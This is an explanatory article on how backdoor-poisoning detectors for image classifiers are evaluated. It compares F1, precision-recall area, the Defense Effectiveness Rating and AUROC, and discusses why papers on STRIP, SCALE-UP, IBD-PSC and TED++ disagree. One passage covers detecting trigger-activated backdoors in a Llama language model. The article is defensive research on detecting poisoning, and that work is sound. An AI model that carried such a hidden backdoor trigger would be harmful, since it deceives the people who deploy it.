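**F1.** Hou and colleagues report F1 next to AUROC for IBD-PSC. F1 measures a detector at one threshold, and it penalises a detector that catches every poisoned image by flagging all images. But the penalty for false positives depends on the share of images that are poisoned. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. If half of the test images are poisoned, its precision is 95% and its F1 is 0.95. If 1% are poisoned, its precision drops to 16% and its F1 to 0.28, although its TPR and FPR are unchanged.

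This makes F1 values from different papers hard to compare unless the papers use the same mix. F1 can also be misleadingly high, because a detector that flags every image in a balanced test set gets an F1 of 0.67.

The **area under the precision–recall curve** is measured on a plot of precision against TPR (also called recall) at all thresholds. Like AUROC, it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it gives more weight to the highest-scoring images. A few clean images with very high scores hardly affect the AUROC of a large test set, but they can reduce precision a lot when poisoned images are rare.

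To benefit from this, the test set needs a realistic share of poisoned images, and nobody knows what that share is. Random scores give an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.5 on a balanced test set, as with AUROC, but about 0.01 on a test set with 1% poisoned images. An area of 0.4 is therefore worse than chance on the first test set and 40 times the chance level on the second.

### The Defense Effectiveness Rating

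None of these measures can compare a detector with a method that repairs the network. The Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) can, because it looks only at what the defence does to the ASR and to clean accuracy:

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔAcc) + 1] / 2

ΔASR is the fall in the attack success rate and ΔAcc is the fall in clean accuracy. If a defence reduces the ASR from 98% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 88%, the DER is (0.93 − 0.05 + 1) / 2 = 0.94. A defence that changes nothing gets 0.5.

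*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses DER to test a new detector on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks and defence results. The detector makes many small changes to the network's parameters and records how the loss (the size of the network's error) changes for each image. If the network handles an image normally, the loss on that image should rise and fall with the losses on trusted images. This correlation is weaker for poisoned images because the network handles the trigger through a different mechanism.

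Keenan and colleagues calculate a detector's DER by counting a flagged clean image as misclassified and a flagged poisoned image as a failed attack. If the ASR and clean accuracy were both 100% without the detector, ΔASR would equal the TPR and ΔAcc would equal the FPR, so the DER would be (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2. This is also the AUROC of a detector whose ROC curve has one point between the two corners. DER is therefore fairly close to an AUROC calculated from a single threshold.

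They tested 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training images poisoned. The best version of their detector that judges images one at a time averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for STRIP, 0.758 for TeCo and 0.800 for ANP, which repairs a network by pruning neurons.

These figures are optimistic because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its best DER. Finding that threshold requires labelled poisoned images, which a user doesn't have. They wanted to give every detector its best chance, which is reasonable for comparing detectors. It is less fair to ANP and the other defences whose results they took from the BackdoorBench leaderboard, since those ran with default settings. For actual use, they suggest setting the threshold from trusted images, for example at an FPR of 5%. The DER at that threshold could be no higher than the reported figure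 and would usually be lower.

Picking the best threshold also hides how badly a detector can fail. AUROC can fall below 0.5, but the DER can't, because the threshold can always be set to flag nothing. STRIP and TeCo both got exactly 0.500 against WaNet on CIFAR-10, which suggests that no threshold worked better than flagging nothing.

DER has two more drawbacks. It gives a percentage point of ASR the same weight as a percentage point of clean accuracy, so a detector that catches every attack but flags 20% of clean images still scores about 0.9. It also depends on how well the attack worked, so a perfect detector scores only 0.8 if the ASR is 60%. This may partly explain why the best one-at-a-time version averaged only 0.63 when 0.1% of the training images were poisoned.

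In the same paper, Keenan and colleagues report AUROC when they test their method on language models. All the methods in that comparison produce scores, so DER's main advantage no longer applies.

### Is AUROC a coherent measure?

AUROC is also disputed for reasons unrelated to backdoors. In *Measuring classifier performance*, David Hand (2009) objected that it evaluates different classifiers by different standards. Suppose that a missed attack and a false alarm each cause some amount of harm. For any ratio between the two amounts, some threshold minimizes the total loss. Hand showed that AUROC is equivalent to averaging these minimum losses over a range of ratios, with weights that depend on the classifier's own scores.

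Two detectors can make different errors and still have the same AUROC. For example, detectors A and B each give only two scores, high and low, and are tested on equal numbers of poisoned and clean images. Detector A gives the high score to 80% of poisoned images and 20% of clean ones. Detector B gives it to 60% of poisoned images and no clean ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.80.

According to Hand, A's figure gives equal weight to two situations, one where a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss and one where it is a quarter as bad. B's figure gives 30% of the weight to a situation where only false alarms matter, and 70% to one where a false alarm is 0.4 times as bad as a miss. But the relative severity of the two mistakes depends on the user's circumstances, and there is no reason for it to change with the detector. Hand proposed replacing AUROC with the H-measure, which applies the same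 distribution of relative severity to every classifier.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that Hand's result depends on assuming that the user always picks the best threshold for the costs. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly chosen test image, and all costs are equally likely, AUROC has a fixed linear relationship to the expected loss. The weights are then the same for every classifier, which removes the inconsistency.

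For equal numbers of poisoned and clean images, their result gives an expected error rate of 0.75 − AUROC/2, which is 35% for both A and B. Even a perfect detector has an expected error rate of 25%, because a random threshold usually splits one of the two groups.

The reply is enough to defend AUROC as a consistent way to compare rankings, which is how most detector papers use it. It is less convincing for somebody who has to run a detector, since nobody would set the threshold at random. Part of Hand's objection still stands: a measure should reflect how much each kind of error matters to the user. If a firewall's FPR can be at most 5%, only the leftmost twentieth of the ROC plot is relevant, but AUROC covers the full width. That firewall could use B, which catches 60% of attacks with no false alarms, but not A, which would flag a fifth of all clean images.

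## Why do papers report different AUROCs for the same detector and attack?

Guo et al., Hou et al. and Le et al. each trained their own backdoored networks, put together their own test images and ran the older detectors themselves. Their reported AUROCs therefore depend on the network and test images as well as the detector and attack. For the same detector and attack, their results sometimes agree to within 0.01 and sometimes differ by more than 0.3.

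### The same detectors in three papers

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for combinations of detector and attack that appear in at least two of the papers. A dash means the paper has no result for that combination.

| Detector | Attack | Guo and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | BadNets | 0.989 | 0.931 | 0.641 |
| STRIP | WaNet | 0.475 | 0.469 | 0.456 |
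| STRIP | Label-Consistent | 0.941 | 0.668 | – |
| STRIP | Blend | – | 0.453 | 0.739 |
| STRIP | IAD | – | 0.962 | 0.987 |
| SCALE-UP | BadNets | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| SCALE-UP | WaNet | 0.918–0.925 | 0.672 | 0.725 |
| SCALE-UP | ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.942 | – |
| SCALE-UP | Ada-Patch | – | 0.941 | 0.796 |
| SCALE-UP | TaCT | – | 0.614 | 0.600 |
| IBD-PSC | BadNets | – | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| IBD-PSC | WaNet | – | 0.984 | 0.974 |
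| IBD-PSC | Ada-Patch | – | 0.999 | 0.886 |
| IBD-PSC | TaCT | – | 0.986 | 0.834 |

The range for SCALE-UP on WaNet covers the version without clean reference images (0.918) and the version with them (0.925).

STRIP's results on BadNets differ the most. STRIP ranks first of five detectors against this attack in the 2023 paper and last of five in the 2025 paper. Sampling error can't explain a gap this large. Even if every AUROC in the table came from only 50 poisoned and 50 clean images, each gap of 0.25 or more would be over three standard errors.

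The three teams also overlap. Yiming Li co-wrote the SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC papers, and Leo Yu Zhang and Wei Luo co-wrote the IBD-PSC and TED++ papers. Shared code may be one reason so many results agree. The overlap also makes the large disagreements more surprising, because the teams did not have to reconstruct each other's methods from written descriptions.

### Which images are in the test?

A trigger doesn't always work. The tester can include every triggered image or only those that the network assigns to the target class. Each poisoned image has the same weight in the pair count, so the AUROC over all of them is a weighted average:

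AUROC(all) = *s* × AUROC(successful) + (1 − *s*) × AUROC(failed),

where *s* is the share of triggered images that fool the network. When a trigger fails, the network has treated the image more or less like a clean one, so the AUROC for failed images is probably close to 0.5.

Guo and colleagues measured the difference for SCALE-UP. They poisoned 0.4% of the CIFAR-10 training images (200 out of 50,000) with BadNets, which left the ASR below 70%. The AUROC was above 0.95 on the triggered images for which the attack succeeded, and above 0.8 on all triggered images. With *s* at 0.7, the formula gives a similar result of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.82.

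Both ways of counting are defensible. A failed trigger does no harm, so letting it through a firewall isn't a mistake. But someone trying to trace an attacker would want to catch the failed attempts too. Keenan and colleagues state that they leave failures out when they test language models. In one of their tests, a Llama model early in training responded to the trigger in only 48% of cases, and their method had an AUROC of 0.987 on the samples that behaved as expected. If they had included the failures, and these had scored like clean samples, the AUROC would have been about 0.73.

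Le and colleagues do not say which triggered images they used, but they probably left out those on which the attack failed. Their Ada-Patch attack on CIFAR-10 has an ASR of 87%, and TED++ has an AUROC of 0.9964 against it. If the 13% that failed had been included and had scored like clean images, the AUROC could not have been above 0.935. The other possibility is that they included the failures and TED++ detects those too.

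AUROC also depends on whether the test includes triggered images from the target class. If the target class is "aeroplane", a triggered aeroplane proves little, because the network would have given that answer anyway. Keenan and colleagues exclude such images, so their CIFAR-10 test has 5,000 clean images but only 4,500 triggered ones. Including them could affect some detectors more than others. TED would probably miss a triggered aeroplane, because nothing would make it move between classes inside the network. SCALE-UP might still detect it, because its label might stay the same when the image is brightened. If these images scored like clean ones, an otherwise perfect detector would get 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.998 on TinyImageNet, where the target class is one of 200.

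The AUROC can also depend on the mix of classes among the clean images. In a BadNets test by Hou and colleagues, SCALE-UP flagged 73% of the clean images in the target class and 29% of those in other classes.

The noisy copies in the SCALE-UP tests are unlikely to explain the difference. Guo and colleagues write that the small amount of noise they added hardly affects the ASR, but in an appendix they restrict a test with noisy images to BadNets and PhysicalBA because only those two attacks withstand random noise. If the noise disabled some of the WaNet triggers, it would have lowered SCALE-UP's AUROC on WaNet, yet the AUROC in that paper is the highest of the three.

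Some papers score the training images instead of images that arrive later. This changes the test because the network has already learned the clean training images along with the poisoned ones. Guo and colleagues suspect that SCALE-UP can fail on simple datasets because the network fits the clean images too closely, which makes their predicted labels as stable as those of poisoned images. The same could happen with clean training images on any dataset. But it doesn't have to be a problem for every detector. IBD-PSC had an AUROC of nearly 1 when Hou and colleagues used it to clean training sets poisoned by three attacks.

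None of this can explain the largest gaps in the table. The ASR for BadNets and WaNet on CIFAR-10 is above 97% in all three papers, so there were hardly any failed attacks to include or leave out. Triggered images from the target class make up at most a tenth of the poisoned set. Even if all of them ranked below every clean image, STRIP's 0.989 on BadNets would fall by only about 0.1, whereas the lowest published value is 0.35 lower. Unless a table contains a mistake, the rest of the difference must come from the networks, the triggers or how the detectors were run.

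### How much does the network matter?

Besides differing in depth (ResNet-34 or ResNet-18), the networks differ in their training, even when the dataset and the attack have the same names.

| | Guo and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training images poisoned | 5–10% | 10% | not stated |
| Random changes to training images | none, except for PhysicalBA | flips and crops | not stated |
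| BadNets trigger | 4 × 4 random pixels | 3 × 3 black-and-white grid | size not stated |
| Target class | chosen at random | class 0 | not stated |

The type of network alone can change the AUROC a lot. When Guo and colleagues repeated their TinyImageNet tests with VGG-19, an older design, the AUROC of SCALE-UP without reference images fell from 0.948 to 0.767 against ISSBA but rose from 0.763 to 0.858 against TUAP. IBD-PSC was more stable when Hou and colleagues tried two other networks on CIFAR-10. Its lowest AUROC across four attacks was 0.937, for WaNet on MobileNet.

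The poisoning rate matters most when it is so low that the network barely learns the trigger. At rates between 2% and 10%, IBD-PSC's AUROC stayed above 0.98 against BadNets, WaNet and BATT. Guo et al. and Hou et al. both used rates in the upper part of that range, so the rate is probably not the main reason their results differ. The TED++ paper doesn't report its poisoning rate, which is a bigger problem for anyone trying to repeat its results.

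Retraining the same network also changes the result, because training starts from random values and processes the images in random order. There is little evidence on how much this affects AUROC. Hou and colleagues trained five clean CIFAR-10 networks with different random seeds, and IBD-PSC flagged between 2.1% and 3.0% of the clean images. For three attacks, they also trained new networks with each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target, and the standard deviation of the AUROC was generally below 0.02. These differences are small, but they come from a single detector that does well almost everywhere. Abad and colleagues' results varied far more when they repeated their BadNets experiments, although they measured the remaining ASR rather than AUROC. The main tables of all three detector papers give one value per attack with no measure of spread.

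### Running somebody else's detector

Two papers can run the same detector with different settings and get different AUROCs. To justify amplifying only the later layers in IBD-PSC, Hou and colleagues also tested it with every layer amplified. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.998 to 0.664 against Blend and from 0.980 to 0.224 against Label-Consistent. A user who set up the method this way by mistake could get the same results and conclude that it doesn't work.

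SCALE-UP's AUROC depends on how many brightened copies it makes. When Guo and colleagues increased the number of copies on TinyImageNet, the AUROC rose, and TUAP was the attack most sensitive to the change. Papers may also run different code for the same detector. Hou and colleagues write in their main text that they ran the older detectors with their official code, but their appendix gives a widely used third-party toolbox as the source for SCALE-UP. The near-identical results on BadNets, PhysicalBA and ISSBA suggest that the toolbox may well be faithful.

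TeCo's settings are known to differ between papers. Liu and colleagues designed it with 15 types of image corruption, while Keenan and colleagues used five. Keenan and colleagues measured a DER of 0.500 against WaNet on CIFAR-10, which implies an AUROC of roughly 0.5 or lower. Hou and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.923 against the same attack. Using a third of the corruptions could have weakened the detector a lot, since its score is the spread of the results across corruption types. But the networks and the poisoning rates also differed, and none of these papers tests both versions on the same network.

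### How many clean images does the defender have?

For detectors that need a clean reference set, its size is one of the few choices whose effect on AUROC has been measured directly. Le and colleagues tested TED and TED++ with 20, 10, 5 and 2 clean images per class. These are the mean AUROCs over nine attacks:

| Clean images per class | TED, CIFAR-10 | TED++, CIFAR-10 | TED, GTSRB | TED++, GTSRB |
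|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

With two images per class on CIFAR-10, TED has only 20 examples of a normal sequence of ranks. It is the detector most affected by having so few images, and the drop in AUROC can be abrupt. Against Blend, its AUROC was 0.992 with five images per class and 0.368 with two.

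The main tables use five clean images per class. On CIFAR-10, this choice makes little difference to the comparison with TED, because TED++ leads by 0.137 with five images and by 0.123 with 20. On GTSRB, the lead falls from 0.051 with five images to 0.028 with 20. TED++ has the higher mean AUROC in every row, but the size of its lead depends on how much clean data the defender has. A defender with 860 trusted photographs of traffic signs (20 for each of 43 classes) would gain fairly little by switching from TED to TED++.

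It's less clear how using five images per class affects the other detectors in those tables. Le and colleagues write that they used five per class "in all experiments", but their table captions give this number only for TED and TED++. IBD-PSC usually uses 100 images, twice the 50 that five per class provides on CIFAR-10. When Guo and colleagues varied the number of reference images on TinyImageNet, the version of SCALE-UP that uses them did best with at least 100 per class. A comparison at five per class is useful to people who have so few images, but it favours a method designed for that situation. Keenan and colleagues, by contrast, set aside 5,000 trusted CIFAR-10 images for their own method, 100 times as many as five per class provides.

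AUROC also depends on which classes the reference set covers. Le and colleagues tested TED++ with whole classes removed from the set. If the network predicted a missing class, TED++ used the most likely class that was still in the set. On CIFAR-10, its mean AUROC was 0.880 with 30 images from six of the ten classes, and 0.946 with only 20 images that covered all ten. But on TinyImageNet, removing 40% of the classes raised the mean from 0.810 to 0.875, which Le and colleagues attribute to less noise in the ranks when there are fewer classes.

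### What might explain the largest gaps?

The papers show that these choices can change an AUROC, but not which choices caused any particular disagreement, because nobody has started from one paper's setup and changed one choice at a time until it matched another's. The explanations below are guesses, some better supported than others.

TED++ reports an AUROC of 0.641 for STRIP against BadNets on CIFAR-10, while the other two papers report values above 0.9. The cause is more likely specific to the BadNets network on CIFAR-10, such as a trigger that fades when STRIP blends the image with others, than a general fault in the code. In the same paper, STRIP has an AUROC of 0.987 against IAD on CIFAR-10 and 0.953 against BadNets on GTSRB, where Hou and colleagues report 0.962. One could check this explanation by running the same STRIP code on networks trained with each paper's trigger.

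For SCALE-UP against WaNet, the original SCALE-UP paper is the outlier. Guo and colleagues trained most of their networks without random flips or crops, which normally keep a network from fitting its training images too closely. SCALE-UP works best when the network has overfitted the trigger, so this could have raised the AUROC. But the results for BadNets and ISSBA agree almost exactly despite the same difference in training, so an explanation specific to WaNet would fit better. One possibility is WaNet's "noise mode", in which the attacker also trains the network on images with slightly wrong warps and correct labels, so that only the exact warp activates the backdoor. Guo and colleagues do not mention using it, and without it the backdoor might be cruder and easier to detect.

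The disagreement about TaCT matters because Le and colleagues conclude that IBD-PSC cannot detect source-specific attacks. Their own AUROC for IBD-PSC against TaCT on CIFAR-10 is 0.834, which is mediocre but far from useless, and Hou and colleagues report 0.986 in their appendix. The two papers report similar AUROCs for the other detectors they both tested against this attack, with 0.614 and 0.600 for SCALE-UP and 0.431 and 0.460 for STRIP. This makes a big difference between the attacks themselves less likely and suggests that the gap comes from how IBD-PSC was run. IBD-PSC amplifies more layers until the network misclassifies more than 60% of its clean reference images, so different reference images could lead to a different number of layers. The test with all layers shows how much that number can matter. The evidence against IBD-PSC is stronger for SSDT, where its AUROC is 0.485, and for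 TaCT on GTSRB, where it is 0.488, but Hou and colleagues have no results for either.

Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP has an AUROC of 0.971 against a source-specific attack on CIFAR-10, while the two later papers report about 0.6 against TaCT. Guo and colleagues don't call their attack TaCT or report whether the trigger had no effect on images from other classes. If it worked on all classes, the attack was not much different from BadNets. Both versions of SCALE-UP and two of the other detectors each have the same AUROC against this attack as against BadNets, to three decimals. A newly trained network would be very unlikely to produce these matches, so the tables may come from the same network or include copied numbers.

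There are other signs of clerical errors. Hou and colleagues give SCALE-UP's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 as 0.731, but the seven values in that row average 0.874. On SubImageNet-200, STRIP and SCALE-UP both have an AUROC of 0.563 and an F1 of 0.356 against WaNet. Two such different methods are very unlikely to match on both measures by chance. Mistakes like these are easy to make in a table with dozens of numbers, and readers can only spot them when the numbers look inconsistent or implausible.

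### What should authors report?

Anyone who wants to reproduce an AUROC needs to know:

- the network, how it was trained, the share of poisoned training images, the exact trigger, the target class and the resulting ASR
- how many poisoned and clean images were in the test, and whether these included failed triggers, images from the target class or altered copies
- which code and settings the authors used for each detector, including the older ones
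- how many clean reference images each detector received, which classes they covered and how the authors chose them
- how many times the authors trained the network and drew the reference images, and how much the AUROC varied.

The last item takes a lot of compute because each repeat on each attack requires another network. Redrawing the reference images takes much less because the network stays the same.

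Releasing the trained networks would remove several of these uncertainties, but the triggered images have to be released too. Keenan and colleagues used networks from BackdoorBench without retraining them, but had to drop BadNets because they could not reproduce its published ASRs. They also dropped Label-Consistent and IAD because the files needed to recreate the triggered images were missing. A file with every image's detection score, true class and predicted class would be smaller than the networks or the triggered images, and would let readers recompute the AUROC with or without the images whose triggers failed.

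## At what AUROC does a detector count as having failed?

The three papers behind the main tables use two different thresholds for failure. Guo and colleagues print an AUROC in red, as a failed case, if it is below 0.55, while Hou and colleagues and Le and colleagues do so below 0.7. An AUROC of 0.6 therefore counts as a failure in two of the papers but not in the third. All three papers state their threshold in a table caption, without giving a reason for it.

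Authors also draw conclusions from these thresholds. Le and colleagues call TED++ the most effective input-level defence because it "does not fail against any of the selected attacks", based on a failure threshold of 0.7 AUROC.

### Where the marks come from

A detector can pass a threshold of 0.55 by doing only slightly better than chance. On test sets as large as those Guo and colleagues used, random scores would almost always give an AUROC within 0.01 of 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.55 is too high to be explained by chance.

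The most likely origin of 0.7 is a textbook on logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Shang, Robinson and Wulff quote the guidelines from its 2013 edition, by Hosmer and colleagues, in *An Overview of the Assessment of Logistic Regression Models*. An AUROC of 0.5 to 0.7 means poor classification, 0.7 to 0.8 acceptable, 0.8 to 0.9 excellent, and 0.9 or more outstanding. Medical papers often credit these labels to Hosmer and Lemeshow. The link to backdoor detection is a guess, based on the "acceptable" range starting at 0.7.

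A good AUROC for a detector depends on the task. *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)*, a paper on deaths after heart attacks, uses AUROC to measure differences between hospitals. It proposes calling the differences large at 0.66 to 0.72 and very large above that. This is reasonable because the choice of hospital should have only a modest effect on who survives. A backdoor detector looks for something that is present in every poisoned image and absent from every clean one, so 0.7 is a low standard for it.

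The labels vary even within medicine. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) quotes one source that calls an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.7 "poor" and another that calls it "acceptable". The paper says the cut-offs "have no scientific basis" and come from a preference for round numbers.

White and colleagues suspected that researchers treat these round numbers as targets. They extracted 306,888 values from the abstracts of medical papers, left out the confidence limits, and compared the distribution of the rest with a smooth curve. They found clear excesses just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and shortfalls just below. The pattern also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that doesn't select papers for impact, which suggests that authors cause at least part of it, for example by trying many models and reporting the best. A smaller gap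 at 0.54 to 0.55 surprised them. They suggest that some researchers consider such values too close to 0.5, since anything below 0.55 rounds down to it. Guo and colleagues may have reasoned similarly when they chose their cutoff.

This evidence comes from medical papers, not backdoor papers. The new detectors also did not need inflated scores to pass 0.70. In the main tables of the papers that introduced them, the lowest AUROC is 0.763 for SCALE-UP, 0.940 for IBD-PSC and 0.792 for TED++. For older detectors, researchers have the opposite incentive, since a new method looks better if its rivals fail. But the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB tables of Le and colleagues contain only two values between 0.65 and 0.70 and five between 0.70 and 0.75. These are too few for a proper test, though they don't suggest that scores cluster just below 0.70.

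### How the mark changes the verdict

The table below counts how many of each detector's nine AUROCs in the TED++ paper would fail under three different marks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: below 0.55 | below 0.7 | below 0.9 | GTSRB: below 0.55 | below 0.7 | below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| STRIP | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| IBD-PSC | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
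| TED | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| TED++ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All (of 45) | 5 | 11 | 22 | 9 | 11 | 19 |

Raising the failure threshold from an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.7 more than doubles the failures on CIFAR-10 but adds only two on GTSRB, where most AUROCs below 0.7 are also below 0.55. The choice of threshold also affects which detector looks more reliable, since TED has fewer failures on CIFAR-10 than IBD-PSC at 0.55 but more at 0.7.

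TED++ passes in every case in this table, since its lowest AUROC is 0.9138. On TinyImageNet, it would fail against two of the four attacks at a threshold of 0.9, with an AUROC of 0.8822 for BadNets and 0.7920 for SSDT. Le and colleagues also write that its AUROC is above 0.95 "in almost all cases". With five clean images per class, it exceeds 0.95 in 10 of the 18 results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and one of the four on TinyImageNet. With 20 per class, it exceeds 0.95 in 17 of the 18 results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

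Guo and colleagues did not benefit from using a lower threshold. Their detector, SCALE-UP, would also have passed at 0.7, and that threshold would have added two failures by older detectors to each of their two tables.

### From AUROC to the share of attacks caught

Whether an AUROC of 0.7 is acceptable depends partly on how many attacks the detector would catch. The AUROC alone doesn't determine that number, but a simple model of the scores gives a rough estimate.

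Suppose that the detection scores of clean images follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of poisoned images follow the same bell curve, shifted up by a distance *d′*. *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* describes this as perhaps the most common model of the ROC curve. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, a threshold *c* gives

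FPR = 1 − Φ(*c*) and TPR = 1 − Φ(*c* − *d′*).

Solving the first equation for *c* and putting the result into the second gives

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + *d′*).

The AUROC determines *d′*. Take a random poisoned image and a random clean one and subtract the clean score from the poisoned score. The difference follows a normal distribution with a mean of *d′* and a variance of 2, because the two variances add up. It is positive with probability Φ(*d′*/√2), and this probability is the AUROC. Therefore

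*d′* = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC).

For an AUROC of 0.7, Φ⁻¹(0.7) is 0.524, and multiplying by √2 gives a *d′* of 0.742. At an FPR of 5%, Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645. Adding *d′* gives −0.903, and Φ(−0.903) is 0.18, so the detector catches 18% of attacks.

| AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | FPR needed to catch 80% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 7% | 2% | 75% |
| 0.70 | 18% | 6% | 54% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 13% | 36% |
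| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 7% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 0.7% |

A detector at the stricter of the two pass marks would catch 20% of attacks while flagging 5% of clean images. At an AUROC of 0.55, it would barely beat flagging images at random, which catches 5% of attacks at the same false positive rate.

Real scores need not follow this model. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives a more general formula that allows the two groups to have different spreads, but describes even this version as theoretical and not occurring in real life. If we assume no model, an AUROC of 0.7 is compatible with any TPR from 0 to 74% at an FPR of 5%. The upper limit is 74% because the ROC curve never falls, so a TPR of 74% at that point guarantees an area of at least 0.74 × 0.95, or about 0.7.

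Two of TED's results show how much this can matter near the failure threshold. TED had an AUROC of 0.6860 and an F1 of 0.0385 against TaCT on CIFAR-10, and an AUROC of 0.7396 and an F1 of 0.6301 against Ada-Blend on GTSRB. If each test had 50 poisoned and 50 clean images, as seems likely, TED caught one poisoned image and flagged one clean one in the first test, and caught 23 poisoned images with no false alarms in the second. The model predicts a TPR of about 9% in the first case, which is compatible with one catch in 50. In the second case it predicts only 23% even at an FPR of 5%, half the TPR that TED achieved.

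### A pass mark on the TPR

Some papers set a pass mark on the TPR instead. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) counts a detector as successful against an attack if its TPR is above 80%. The paper is about cleaning training sets rather than checking incoming images. Its method, confusion training, trains a network on the suspect data together with trusted images that have random wrong labels. The wrong labels stop the network from learning the ordinary classes, but it still learns the trigger, so the images whose given labels it still predicts are suspicious.

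This rule is easier to interpret than an AUROC cutoff, but it sets no limit on the FPR, so a detector that flags every image passes. Qi and colleagues name a low FPR as a goal and report the FPR next to every TPR. But under their rule, an older method called Spectral Signatures succeeds against WaNet on CIFAR-10 with a TPR of 87.2% and an FPR of 48.0%. It removed nearly half of the clean training images, and a network trained on the remaining images had an accuracy of 87.4%, compared with 93.0% without any defence.

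More false alarms are acceptable when a detector filters training data than when it acts as a firewall. With only 250 trusted images, confusion training discarded up to about a fifth of the clean CIFAR-10 images, yet the retrained networks were still more than 91% accurate. A firewall with the same FPR would reject about one in five normal requests.

A TPR above 80% may not be enough to stop the attack. Activation Clustering, an older method, removed 95.6% of the Blend-poisoned images from GTSRB, but a network trained on the remaining data still had an ASR of 71.8%. Under a second rule from Qi and colleagues, a defence succeeds only if the ASR falls below 20%, so Activation Clustering fails here despite its high TPR.

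Adding an FPR limit would make the rule much stricter than any of the AUROC cutoffs. Under the normal model, catching 80% of attacks at an FPR of 5% requires an AUROC of about 0.96. In the TED++ paper, only 16 of the 45 CIFAR-10 results and 10 of the 45 GTSRB results reach that value.

### AUROCs far below 0.5

On GTSRB, Le and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.2145 for SCALE-UP against Trojan and 0.3007 against WaNet. Hou and colleagues report 0.322 for SCALE-UP against IAD on SubImageNet-200. In these tests, SCALE-UP generally scored poisoned images as less suspicious than clean ones. Even if the Trojan result came from only 50 poisoned and 50 clean images, it would be about six standard errors below 0.5, too far to be explained by chance.

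Hou and colleagues describe two effects of multiplying and capping pixel values that can cause this. Black and white pixels stay unchanged, so a clean image with many of them tends to keep its label and looks poisoned. In a poisoned image, brightening can turn large areas white and wipe out the trigger, so the label changes and the image looks clean. If both effects are common, clean images tend to score as more suspicious than poisoned ones. This is a plausible explanation for the GTSRB results, but Le and colleagues did not test it. The effects must also depend on the attack, since SCALE-UP has an AUROC of 0.9025 against BadNets on the same dataset.

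Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.7855 against Trojan and 0.6993 against WaNet, still just below the 0.7 mark, but lower it to 0.0975 against BadNets. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't work out the right direction from clean reference images, because these show what normal scores look like but not whether poisoned images score higher or lower. Practising on home-made backdoors doesn't solve this either, because a defender who practised on BadNets would choose the wrong direction for Trojan.

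One compromise is to flag images whose scores are unusually high or unusually low. The table shows how well this would work under the normal model, with a total FPR of 5%.

| Images flagged | TPR against Trojan | TPR against BadNets |
|---|---|---|
| highest scores | 0.3% | 57% |
| lowest scores | 30% | less than 0.1% |
| both extremes | 20% | 45% |

Flagging both extremes would sacrifice some detection of BadNets for modest protection against Trojan. It would probably work less well for SCALE-UP than the table suggests, because many clean images share the lowest of SCALE-UP's few possible scores, and flagging that score would cause many false alarms.

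The direction of the ranking can change while the attack stays the same. TED's AUROC against Blend on GTSRB was 0.9320 with five clean images per class and 0.1400 with two. TED flags deviations from the normal pattern in any direction, so the 0.1400 means the poisoned images fitted the pattern better than the clean ones did.

### Results too close to call

A pass mark gives a yes-or-no result even when the AUROC's margin of error is too large to support one. With 50 poisoned and 50 clean images, any AUROC between about 0.59 and 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval that includes a pass mark of 0.7, so the test can't show whether the detector passes. With 10,000 images of each kind, that range shrinks to about 0.69 to 0.71.

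All three of TED's failures on CIFAR-10 fall in the wider range, with AUROCs of 0.6228, 0.6288 and 0.6860. Any one of them could be a pass that scored low because of the particular test images, but it is unlikely that all three are. TED's pass against Ada-Blend on GTSRB, at 0.7396, is just as uncertain. On TinyImageNet, TED++'s 0.7920 against SSDT only just clears the mark, because its interval starts at about 0.70.

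An AUROC's distance from the failure mark is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector has failed, unless the reader also knows the size of the test set. SCALE-UP reports an AUROC of 0.540 for the Frequency detector against ISSBA on TinyImageNet, 0.01 below the mark of 0.55. Guo and colleagues used the full test set, so we can be more confident that this is a failure than that TED's 0.6228 is, even though TED's score is nearly 0.08 below its mark.

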